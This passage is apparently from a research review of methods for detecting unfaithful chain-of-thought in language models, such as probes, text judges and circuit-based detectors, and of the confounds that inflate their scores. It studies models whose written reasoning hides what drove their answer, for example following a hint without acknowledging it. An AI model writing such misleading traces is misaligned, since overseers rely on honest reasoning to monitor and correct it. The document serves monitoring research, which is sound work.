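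The text judge is harder for the probe to beat. Without any training examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.679 on incorrect answers from all four models in the benchmark, about the same as the probe's 0.67. It scored only 0.599 on Llama's traces alone. Angdembay and colleagues recalculated the probe's score on those same traces for a direct comparison and got 0.656. A difference of 0.057 is small for 144 traces, so the probe isn't clearly better than a cheap, fairly old judge.

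The two detectors seem to pick out different traces. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Putting the scores on the same scale and averaging them raised the AUROC to 0.699, and the improvement over the judge alone had a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.19. This is modest evidence that the activations add something the judge misses. However, a combination with trained weights reached only 0.666. Help would be most useful on the third of traces where the judge gave middling scores, and there the probe scored 0.536, though on only 48 traces.

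Llama computed these activations from the question and the trace, so they can't contain any information beyond what that text and Llama's weights determine. They can show how Llama processes the text, for example whether it would normally endorse a step it wrote. Another model reading the same text has no direct access to that, but a judge that understood Llama well enough could in principle reach the same verdict as the probe.

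### Probes against readers of the trace

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) had already compared probes with people and text judges on a different task in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*. They gave reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from the trace whether the final response would be safe. A trace might contain both ideas for smuggling drugs and a statement that smuggling is illegal, and the final response could still give instructions.

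On 313 harmful prompts from the StrongReject benchmark, a linear probe had an F1 score of 69.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that get flagged, here on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, scored 52.1, and a text classifier trained for the task scored 43.6. In a test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, and said they had relied on misleading cues such as length.

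The probe's advantage was less consistent in other models. On a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe had the highest F1 score, but a classifier for harmful text ranked the cases better overall. Another limitation is that the labels record whether the response was safe. A trace can faithfully describe a model wavering between refusal and compliance without revealing which it will choose, so the probe could predict the outcome better than a reader even if the trace was faithful.

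Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, made the comparison on reasoning driven by hints. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, AQuA, CommonsenseQA and the science set ARC-Challenge. They asked each question without a hint, then once per answer option, with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt giving the "correct choice". The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain a changed answer, although it could explain many of the changed answers attributed to hints in the Llama experiment.

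The study calls a response "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted answer and "aligned" if it would have given that answer anyway. In both cases the model gives the hinted answer and its trace argues for it, so the text may not show whether the hint changed the answer. The study excluded traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", but did not apply this filter to the earlier-answer hints, so some of those traces may refer openly to the earlier answer.

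Their probe was a nonlinear one called a Recursive Feature Machine. It predicts the label of a new activation x from its similarity to each training activation x′,

similarity = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L),

where M is a matrix that weights the directions in activation space and L sets how fast similarity falls with distance. After each fit, the method recalculates M to give more weight to the directions that affect the prediction most. It repeats this ten times. It generally beat a linear probe, except on Llama after the reasoning.

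The text judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the prompt with the hint, an explanation of the hint, the whole trace and the answer, and scored how likely it was that the answer depended on the hint. A probe at the end of the reasoning beat the judge by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrow one for Llama. A probe applied before the first token of reasoning did about as well as the judge, even though the judge had the whole trace. The paper plots these comparisons but doesn't state the scores.

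It does give figures for a harder version of the early test, in which the probe also has to rule out cases where the model will not follow the hint. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, datasets and hint types, so the activations at the end of the prompt carry some information about whether the model will follow the hint.

These results don't show that behavioural tests fail on such traces. The judge was competitive with the early probe, and a better behavioural test was available. Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled each response by asking the same question without the hint. An auditor who knew the hint, as GPT-5-nano did, could do the same and reproduce the labels exactly. The probe beat only a text judge, though it avoids the extra run, which may be worthwhile in practice.

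The label may also be largely predictable from whether the final answer is correct. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 four-option questions right, and each question is then repeated with a hint towards each option in turn. In 100 of these 400 cases, the hint matches the model's own answer, and 25 of those answers are wrong. In the other 300, the hint points to a different option, which is correct in only 25 cases. If the model follows all 300 of these hints equally often, about 92% of its switches end in a wrong answer. A rule that flagged every wrong answer as motivated would then have an AUROC of 0.83. Neither the probe nor the judge had the answer key, but both may have detected signs that the hinted option was implausible. Comparing them separately on right and wrong answers, as in the FaithCoT-Bench audit, would show how much this affected their scores.

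Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots probed and steered individual unfaithful passages in hint-driven traces, in a 2026 workshop paper that Angdembay and colleagues cite. This comes closer to locating the unfaithful part of a trace than classifying the whole trace does.

### Comparing a trace with the model's circuits

A more ambitious approach is to compare the written reasoning with the computation behind it. The group that built FaithCoT-Bench tried this with a detector called CIE-Scorer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes its four stages.

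1. The detector selects a few important tokens in each sentence. It drops those the model was nearly certain to write, replaces each remaining one with an alternative, and lets the model finish the sentence. A token is important if this changes the sentence's meaning or the model's later predictions.
2. It traces a circuit for each sentence. Circuit tracing replaces the feed-forward networks with an approximation built from many features, few of which are active at once. It then calculates how much each feature contributes to later ones, by multiplying the feature's activation by the strength of its connection. The result is a graph of contributions.
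3. A small neural network turns each graph into a vector, which represents the sentence "internally". The "external" vector is the average of the sentence's activations at layer 15, adjusted by another small network.
4. The detector links the sentences into an internal graph and an external graph and measures the distance between them. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The distance is the lowest possible cost of matching the sentences in one graph to those in the other, where

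cost = α × (difference in links) + (1 − α) × (difference in vectors),

summed over the matched sentences with squared differences. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the links count compared with the content.

The "external" side of this comparison also consists of activations, and both small networks learn from human labels to give small distances to traces labelled faithful and large distances to those labelled unfaithful. A large distance therefore shows that a trace resembles those the annotators called unfaithful, but it doesn't establish that the trace's text and computation diverge.

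Some evidence supports that claim. Shen, Tan and colleagues didn't tell the detector during training which kind of unfaithfulness a trace had, yet different kinds produced different mismatches. Post-hoc reasoning correlated more with differences in content (0.58) than with differences in links (0.22). For traces whose steps lacked a real connection to the question or answer, the correlation was 0.24 for content and 0.61 for links.

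They compared the detector with 11 other methods on FaithCoT-Bench, using Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the accuracy of calling every trace faithful, calculated from the benchmark's current label counts for all four models.

| Subject | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | Best other method | CIE-Scorer, F1 | Best other method | Calling every trace faithful, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 68 |
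| TruthfulQA | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 | 72 |
| AQuA | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 77 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 | 60 |

CIE-Scorer has the highest accuracy and F1 on all four subjects, but its gains in accuracy are less impressive when compared with the last column. On LogiQA and AQuA, a detector that never flagged a trace would be about as accurate, if Llama's traces are faithful as often as those in the benchmark as a whole. CIE-Scorer's accuracy exceeds the last column by the most on HLE-Bio, where Llama wrote only about 40 traces. F1 is more informative, because a detector that never flagged a trace would find no unfaithful ones and score zero. The gains in F1 are only 1.4 to 4.2 points, and on three of the four subjects the runner-up is a text judge with a detailed scoring guide.

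The detector was compared with 11 other methods, but none was a plain probe on the same activations, so we can't tell whether the circuits are worth the added complexity. Removing the network that encodes the circuits lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points, but that only shows that the circuits help within this design. The evaluation also mixes right and wrong answers, so some of the detector's accuracy may come from recognising errors.

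### Tracking words inside the activations

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, did include plain probes. Their detector, VERITAS, describes activations in terms of words. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the model's final layer at that token and later ones. Averaged over ordinary text, this gives a matrix for each layer,

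J(ℓ) = average of Σ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), summed over positions t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J(ℓ), then applies the model's usual output step to get the words that the activation makes more likely. The logit lens skips the multiplication. The Jacobian lens gives each word a direction at each layer, so Wang and colleagues could compare layers using the same vocabulary.

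VERITAS starts with questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful trace. It divides each trace into fifths and subtracts the unfaithful activations from the faithful ones at every layer. The words whose directions best match the difference become "anchors". For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations align with the anchors, at which layers and in which fifths, and how the alignment changes. A logistic regression then uses these measurements to classify the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

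Besides FaithCoT-Bench, they used 1,016 traces from BonaFide, the benchmark that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built to test faithfulness metrics. In each trace, one of ten models followed a misleading hint. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and 87.5% are unfaithful. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Chance is 0.5. The FaithCoT-Bench figures are averages over its four subjects.

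| Detector | BonaFide, Qwen3-4B | BonaFide, Llama-3.1-8B | FaithCoT-Bench, Qwen3-4B | FaithCoT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Plain probe at the last token | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Tracking the answer's probability | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Text judge | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Across both benchmarks, VERITAS beats the plain probe by about 10 percentage points (a relative gain of 16%, the figure given in the abstract). The comparison somewhat favours VERITAS, because Wang and colleagues report its best configuration but fixed the plain probe's layer in advance. On BonaFide with Qwen3, a plain probe that averaged its scores over the whole trace had a slightly higher AUROC than VERITAS (0.898 against 0.883).

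The text judges were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so beating them is weak evidence against text judges in general. The behavioural method that tracks the answer's probability through the trace does better than chance, and on FaithCoT-Bench with Qwen3 it beats the plain probe.

Wrong answers again make the results hard to interpret. A rule that called every wrong answer unfaithful would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.70 on FaithCoT-Bench as a whole, close to the averages for VERITAS. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the rule would do worse within subjects such as HLE-Bio, where nearly all the answers are wrong. But without separate results for right and wrong answers, we can't tell how much of what VERITAS detects is unfaithfulness rather than wrong answers.

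The most serious limitation is that most of the activations come from a model that didn't write the trace. Wang and colleagues fed every trace through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, regardless of which model had written it. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the traces in FaithCoT-Bench, yet VERITAS did slightly better there with Qwen3 than with Llama. Qwen3's activations in those tests show how it processes another model's text, and they contain no information about the original computation beyond what is in that text. VERITAS with Qwen3 is in effect a trained text judge that uses activations, so its success suggests that the text contains more evidence about faithfulness than the prompted judges found.

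That is especially likely on BonaFide, where the label depends on what the trace acknowledges. The anchors that best separated its faithful traces included "text", "provided" and "statement". Traces that discuss information from the prompt would probably align with these words.

### Do any of these studies also measure timing?

None of these studies shows both that behavioural tests perform at chance on a set of traces and that the model formed its answer earlier in the unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues come close to showing the first for Llama's wrong answers, if we leave out the text judge, but they don't measure when the answer formed. The circuit-based detector compares a trace sentence by sentence but reduces the result to a single distance.

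VERITAS does follow the trace over time. On AQuA, Wang and colleagues found that faithful and unfaithful traces looked the same in the later layers for the first 30% of the reasoning. The unfaithful ones then aligned less and less with the anchors, and their alignment dropped sharply in the final fifth. This shows when the two groups diverge in Qwen3's activations, but not when the model that wrote each trace settled on its answer, which could have happened well before any difference appeared.

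The early probe by Mirtaheri and Belkin comes closest to a combination, because it predicts a kind of unfaithful reasoning before the model writes any of it. But it predicts that the model will end up following the hint, and the hint could still take effect halfway through the reasoning.

They also measured how accurately a probe could recover the option named in the hint at different points in the trace. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an expert's suggestion, accuracy was 0.99 at the start, close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But at the end of the trace, probes could recover the hinted option even when the model went on to choose a different one. The accuracy curve therefore measures information about the hint, which stays in the prompt throughout, and we can't use it to determine when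 the model adopted the hinted answer.

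## What else could a successful probe be reading?

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the labelled property. For example, probes at the end of a trace could recover the hinted option even when the model had chosen a different one, so their success there is weak evidence about the model's decision. A probe could also be picking up the next word, the difficulty of the question or the style of the trace. Most of these possibilities have a control that is easy to run, and the controls often change the conclusion. On the hint-induced flips, simple baselines close more than half the gap between chance and the probe's score.

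### The next word

When a model weighs several candidates, it writes down their names, and just before each name its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe trained to find the final answer could pick up this information whenever the next candidate is also the final answer. Han and colleagues separated the two signals by training one probe to predict the candidate the model will name next (M) and another to predict its final answer (F), using activations from the same positions.

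Their main task was a synthetic puzzle called DecisionDepth, in which a model applies rules to find the right candidate among several. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. Han and colleagues kept the 353 correct traces that mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, and took the token just before the first such mention. M and F always differ at these tokens. Each probe reduces the activation to four numbers, does the same with a vector for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the largest dot product.

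The probe for M was right 96.6% of the time and the probe for F 22.1% of the time. Their chance levels differ slightly. If there are K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtract each chance level and call the difference the emission gap:

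gap = (accuracy for M − chance for M) − (accuracy for F − chance for F)
= (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186)
= 0.732 − 0.035, or about 0.70.

The gap was 0.575 for Llama-3.1-8B. The next mention is expected to be readable at the last layer, where the model has to produce the next token. But the same pattern held in Qwen from layer 20 of 32 upwards, and probes for the final answer stayed close to chance at every layer tested.

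They also measured the probe's accuracy on the final answer near the point where the model states it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before that point, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Researchers who measured only the final answer could have mistaken this late rise for the moment when the model decided.

The low score for F might only mean that the probe was too weak to find the answer. To check this, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the full vector, 31.7% with a tenth of it and 24.9% with a thirtieth. The unmodified activations gave 22.1%, so any final-answer signal in that direction is weaker than the smallest one they added. Llama's score fell between the scores for the two smaller additions. This control makes the negative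 result more informative than most, but the model might represent its answer along a different direction from the one they tested.

The result does not generalise to all traces. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MMLU with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, using the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues, and found the final answer much easier to read than the next option letter mentioned. They included every position in the reasoning where the next option letter within 64 tokens differed from the final one. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter did so by 23.

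The two gains aren't quite comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing. A probe that always gave the same letter for a question could predict the final answer perfectly, but could be right about the next mention at most 58% of the time. Still, the next mention can't explain the final-answer probe's success at positions where the next mention and the final answer differ. It also can't easily explain the success of probes on yes-or-no questions, because those probes read the activations before the reasoning begins, when the model is about to write an ordinary first word.

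Nobody knows why the two experiments disagree, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running two models on both tasks, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth under the new set-up. They rightly did not treat this as evidence that the activations lacked the information, since a probe can fail to learn from its training examples even when the information is there.

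### An answer already in the text

Late in a trace, the model has often already written its answer, and a probe can detect that answer from the activations. Researchers can avoid this by using only positions before the answer first appears. Attention at each position covers only the text up to that point, so a later statement of the answer can't affect these activations. Researchers don't have to delete anything or run the model again.

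The first appearance of the answer can be hard to locate. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) searches the trace for the correct number standing on its own. This is cautious, since a number such as 12 might appear as an intermediate result long before it becomes the answer. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, the paper uses a language model to find the earliest passage that states the complete answer. Both methods search for the correct answer, so a researcher who wants to predict the model's own answer would have to search for that instead. Otherwise, the check would miss the leak in traces that end in an error.

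On MMLU, Han and colleagues found that the final-answer probe still beat the baseline by 40 points at positions before the model had mentioned any option. On the 242 questions with usable positions both before and after the first mention of the final option, its accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. So the text helped, but the probe already had most of its accuracy before the option was mentioned. A rule that copied the most recently mentioned letter gained only 18 points. On the 102 questions that Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted Qwen's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it wasn't just solving the questions.

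If a researcher needs activations from the end of a trace, the alternative is answer-stripping, which means deleting the sentences that state the answer and running the model on what remains. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, show that this may remove little. They gave finished traces to language models and asked for the answer. (Their "probe" is the language model that reads the trace, not a classifier on activations.) In one set-up, accuracy on a harder version of MMLU was 58.3% with the question alone and 84.3% with the trace.

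They then removed every sentence that stated an answer, which cut 3% to 11% of the words, depending on the dataset. Accuracy did not change detectably on that benchmark or on a set of medical questions, and it fell by about half a percentage point on LogiQA. When they instead cut traces from the end, accuracy declined smoothly as they removed more, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed.

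Wang and Wei were studying why traces help, but their result limits what answer-stripping can establish. If another model can recover the answer from a stripped trace, a probe might recover it from the same clues. Passing the control therefore rules out copying a stated answer, but doesn't show that the probe has found something the text leaves out. Probing at positions before the answer is first mentioned has the same limitation, although a very early position leaves less text to work with.

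### Hard questions

For probes that sort faithful traces from unfaithful ones, the label can be predictable from the question alone. This can happen with hint-induced flips because they come only from problems the model first got wrong. Angdembay and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B every problem in the test sets of AQuA-RAT and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and labelled the correct solutions "genuine", up to a limit. They then asked the failed problems again with a hint towards the right answer, which produced 185 flips for Llama and 70 for Qwen, against 428 and 464 genuine traces.

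Every trace in both groups ends in a correct answer, so the probe couldn't separate the groups by correctness. Angdembay and colleagues also left the hint out of the text they used for probing, so the probe couldn't simply detect a sentence from the user. But the flips come from problems the model had failed, and the genuine traces come from problems it had solved. A probe could therefore tell the groups apart by detecting how hard the problem was, or the model's lack of confidence on hard problems, without detecting anything about faithfulness.

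To measure this, they trained a probe on activations from the question alone and two classifiers on the text of the traces, one using surface features and the other using RoBERTa embeddings.

| Input | Llama, AUROC | Qwen, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, question and trace | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Activations, question only | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Surface features | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| RoBERTa's summary of the text | 0.611 | 0.751 |

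The question-only probe scores well above chance before the model has written any of the trace. Reporting only the first row would therefore greatly overstate how much the probe learned from the reasoning. The full probe scores 0.11 higher than the question-only probe for Llama and 0.17 higher for Qwen. Some of this gain may still reflect difficulty, because a model that finds a problem hard may write an awkward step or use a roundabout method. A transfer test gives better evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation for Llama.

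Angdembay and colleagues also tried a stricter set of flips, limited to problems the model had failed on two further attempts. Only 47 of Llama's 185 flips and 20 of Qwen's 70 qualified. The cross-validated AUROC rose to 0.818 for Llama and 0.837 for Qwen, which they take as a sign of cleaner labels. That is plausible, since a model that keeps failing a problem is more likely to have needed the hint. But the selection also makes the flipped problems harder while the genuine ones stay as easy as before, which would raise a question-only probe's score too. The increase could therefore come from cleaner labels, the wider gap in difficulty, or both.

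Using the same problems for both groups mostly rules out difficulty as an explanation. In another experiment, Angdembay and colleagues had models either solve a problem or write a convincing derivation of an answer they supplied, and removed the instruction before probing. The probes still worked, with AUROCs of 0.739 for Llama and 0.809 for Qwen. But a justification written on request may not resemble the unfaithful reasoning that arises without such a request.

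In other studies too, the text of the question is enough to predict much of what a probe predicts. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) used a model's activations from before it wrote anything to predict whether its reasoning would reach the correct answer. On olympiad problems, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 76.4% accurate, with chance at 50%. A classifier built on BERT, another small language model, used only the text of the prompt and was 69.1% accurate. It therefore achieved about 70% of the probe's gain over chance, presumably by recognising kinds of problems that Llama tends to fail.

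### Style

A model may also write differently when it works towards a known answer. Its trace might be shorter, use fewer equations, or begin with a different phrase. A probe could detect these differences, but so could a simple analysis of the text, and the activations would then add no information.

A fair text baseline differs from the probe only in its input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this well for a different problem, recognising unsafe prompts. It trains the same type of classifier on the same data splits, but replaces the activations with word counts, pairs of neighbouring words, sequences of three to five characters, or just the length of the prompt. The probe then has to beat the best of these baselines. Using the best one matters because a researcher who tried only length could easily conclude that style played no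 part.

For Qwen, the strongest text classifier on the hint-induced flips was based on RoBERTa. It scored 0.751, which was 0.084 below the probe, but Qwen had only 70 flips. The surface features came closer to the probe in another version of the experiment, where the hint was an impersonal note giving the answer key's answer. For Llama, they scored 0.704 and the probe scored 0.731, so most of what the probe found in Llama's activations in that version was also available from simple properties of the text.

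The probe had a larger lead on LogiQA, scoring 0.672 for Llama and 0.793 for Qwen, against 0.547 and 0.607 for the surface features. The mathematical traces seem to have contained more stylistic clues than the logical ones, so a text baseline from one dataset can't be used for another.

Afzal and colleagues report that a probe on a model's activations predicts success better than a classifier that reads the text. Before the reasoning began, the probe was more accurate for all six combinations of model and dataset. Its smallest lead, for Mistral-7B on Chinese school exam problems, was 1.6 points on a test set of 1,000 problems, which is about the size of the sampling error. For the same model on AQuA, the text classifier was slightly more accurate than the probe at every measurement from 60% to 90% of the way through the trace, for example 66.7% against 64.1% at 70%. The probe moved ahead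 again only on the complete trace, with 80.2% against 71.8%.

No text baseline can fully establish that a probe is reading information missing from the text, because a stronger model given the same text might match the probe. Beating BERT or RoBERTa shows that the information is easier to extract from the activations than from the text with those encoders. That may be enough for a practical detector, but it is weaker evidence that the text doesn't contain the information.

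### Wrong answers

In FaithCoT-Bench, unfaithful traces are much more likely than faithful ones to end in a wrong answer, so a probe that detects only whether the answer is correct would appear to detect faithfulness.

A successful probe may be detecting whether the model's answer is right, even without access to the answer key. Afzal and colleagues predicted from Llama's activations whether its answer would be right, with 60% to 76% accuracy depending on the dataset. Suppose a probe correctly classifies both right and wrong answers 76% of the time and detects nothing else. It would flag about 60% of the unfaithful traces and 39% of the faithful ones. For a detector with only yes-or-no outputs, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares, or about 0.60 here. With a few hundred traces, a researcher could report this probe as a statistically significant detector of unfaithfulness.

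Text judges can also confuse incorrect answers with unfaithful reasoning. In the audit by Angdembay and colleagues, the judge was instructed that correctness was not the question, but its unfaithfulness scores still distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.684.

Testing the detector separately on right and wrong answers, as that audit did, controls for correctness. Within each group, the flag for wrong answers gives every trace the same value, so it scores exactly 0.5. The drawback is a smaller sample in each group.

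Stratifying by correctness still leaves smaller differences within each group. Some wrong answers are near misses and others are wild guesses, and annotators may have treated them differently. A probe could then succeed partly by measuring the model's confidence. Using hint-induced flips avoids the correctness confound but introduces the difference in difficulty between the problems.

### A lucky layer

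Researchers rarely know in advance which layer to probe, so they try all of them. A probe for unfaithful wrong answers on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 126 human-labelled traces, reached an AUROC of 0.616 at the best of the model's 28 layers.

To judge that number, suppose the traces divide evenly into n = 63 faithful and m = 63 unfaithful ones. If the scores carry no information, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

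√((n + m + 1) / (12nm)) = √(127 / 47,628) ≈ 0.052.

A score of 0.616 is about 2.2 standard errors above chance. A useless probe on a single layer would do this well about once in 80 attempts, which most researchers would call significant. But Qwen has 28 layers. If the probes on all of them were useless, and their scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would score about 0.60 on average, or about two standard errors above chance. At least one would reach 0.616 in roughly 29% of experiments.

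Layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the one before. Their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the best of 28 real layers has less room for luck than this calculation implies. Cross-validation makes the scores less predictable still. The permutation test that Angdembay and colleagues use avoids having to model any of this. Each shuffle of the labels applies to every layer at once, which preserves the relationship between the layers. If k of B shuffles have a best layer that scores at least as high as the real one, then

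p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Qwen's score of 0.616 had a p-value of 0.32, meaning that nearly a third of the shuffled labellings had a best layer that scored at least as high.

The test shows whether the best score could be luck, but that score is still inflated. When Angdembay and colleagues chose the layer using only the training traces, Qwen's AUROC fell to 0.55.

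Trying several token positions, probe types or label definitions gives a probe more chances to succeed by luck, just as trying several layers does. The permutation test corrects only for the choices that the researcher repeats inside each shuffle. The random seed can also change the result. In one comparison by Han and colleagues, which included positions after the model had named the answer, a single run found no final-answer signal, but the median of three further runs showed one, which changed the verdict.

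### A probe that does the work

A capable enough probe can also compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the standard check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb.

For its control task, "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

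| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are practically equal on the real task. The control task shows that the neural network probe could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

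Later work questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task in which each word keeps the same label in every context may be trivial, since real words change their part of speech with context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, and low selectivity may partly reflect how clearly the model represents each word. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels using the activations, so that the probe's complexity counts against it.

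Chain-of-thought studies often use shuffled labels in place of a control task. Shuffled labels show how well a probe could score by chance, but they are a weak test of its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns random labels to words, and the same words appear in the test data, so a powerful probe can apply what it has memorised to new sentences. If a researcher shuffles labels among whole traces, memorising them doesn't help the probe on new traces. The random-label control for the attention probes on R1 has this weakness. Angdembay and colleagues nevertheless treat shuffling as a check on memorisation as well as chance. This is a minor concern for their own probe, a linear classifier on 50 numbers, but a serious one for larger probes that read a whole trace.

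Increasing the size of the probe gives more direct evidence. Han and colleagues trained four probes to predict the final answer from activations before the reasoning, the largest with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% for the smallest probe to 96% for the largest, but accuracy on held-out examples never exceeded 19.3%, where chance was 17.6%. The larger probes memorised more of the training examples, but they couldn't solve the puzzles and found no answer hidden in the activations.

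A useful control task for reasoning traces needs labels that carry over from training to test data, as word labels do. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built a control task based on position. They copied activations from a trace into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. Their probes predicted whether the answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B across 25 tasks. But activations from early in a trace produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating an activation's position in the trace.

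Two controls tested whether the probe was reading position. The first gave every position its own random label, so a probe could succeed only by distinguishing the positions. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so the probe could use only that position's true success rate. On a task of tracking three objects as people swap them, Qwen's probe scored 0.80 on the real labels, 0.71 on the first control and 0.53 on the second. The activations reveal position quite clearly, but position explains little of the score on the real labels.

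The probes outscored the controls on most tasks. The exception was Qwen on a set of questions about cause and effect, where the probe scored 0.52 and the first control 0.55.

A shuffled-label control can also fail. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison of the next mention and the final answer on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Just before the model named an option other than its final answer, the probe predicted the option about to be named 79% of the time. With shuffled labels it should have been right about a third of the time, but it scored 43%. Models tend to discuss options in order, so the probe could guess that an early mention would be option A without learning anything from the activations. The emission gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.33 when measured from the shuffled score. Han and colleagues had decided beforehand that a failed control would disqualify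 the result, so they did not count it as support.

### Reading a trace and writing it

Most studies save a model's traces as text and extract the activations later by running the model on that text. In principle, if the weights and text are identical, this should produce the same activations as recording them during generation, apart from rounding errors. An activation depends on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point, not on whether the model sampled those tokens or received them from a file.

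Han and colleagues checked this for Qwen3.5-4B by re-extracting its activations from the saved traces. The emission gap at the last layer was 0.694, compared with 0.696 originally. In a later experiment they ran out of memory and had to switch to a different implementation, which they accepted only once its activations and outputs matched the original's exactly on a set of test inputs.

Activations recorded from a completed trace may not match those behind the original answer if the weights or the text differ. Angdembay and colleagues used copies of Llama and Qwen with weights compressed to 4 bits, to fit on two small graphics cards, and took their human-labelled traces from someone else's run of the models. They therefore limit their claim to how a model represents a completed trace.

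The hint-induced flips depart further from the original conditions, because Llama wrote those traces with the hint in its prompt, but Angdembay and colleagues removed the hint before extracting the activations. Removing it prevented a probe from separating the groups by detecting the hint, but it also means the activations can't show Llama attending to the hint or holding the suggested answer in advance. Any effect of the hint can reach the probe only through the words of the trace.

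The probe might be detecting text that Llama considers improbable. Without the hint, Llama is reading a confident derivation of an answer it did not reach when it first tried the problem, and it might give some of those steps a low probability. The genuine traces, which Llama wrote without a hint, would contain fewer such steps. The reported results don't test this, but a simple check would be to calculate the average probability Llama gives each token of a trace and see how well that average separates the groups. If it separated them as well as the probe does, a behavioural test would be enough, because the average requires only output probabilities.

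Keeping the hint in the prompt would reproduce the original activations, but both groups would then need hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin used this design to compare hints that changed the answer with hints that agreed with it. It suits questions about what happens while a model writes. Activations from re-reading can still support a useful detector, since an auditor usually has a finished trace and wants to know whether to trust it.

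| Other explanation | Control | What passing shows | What passing does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next word | Predict the next candidate from the same activations | The final answer is readable when the model is about to name something else | The model has settled on that answer |
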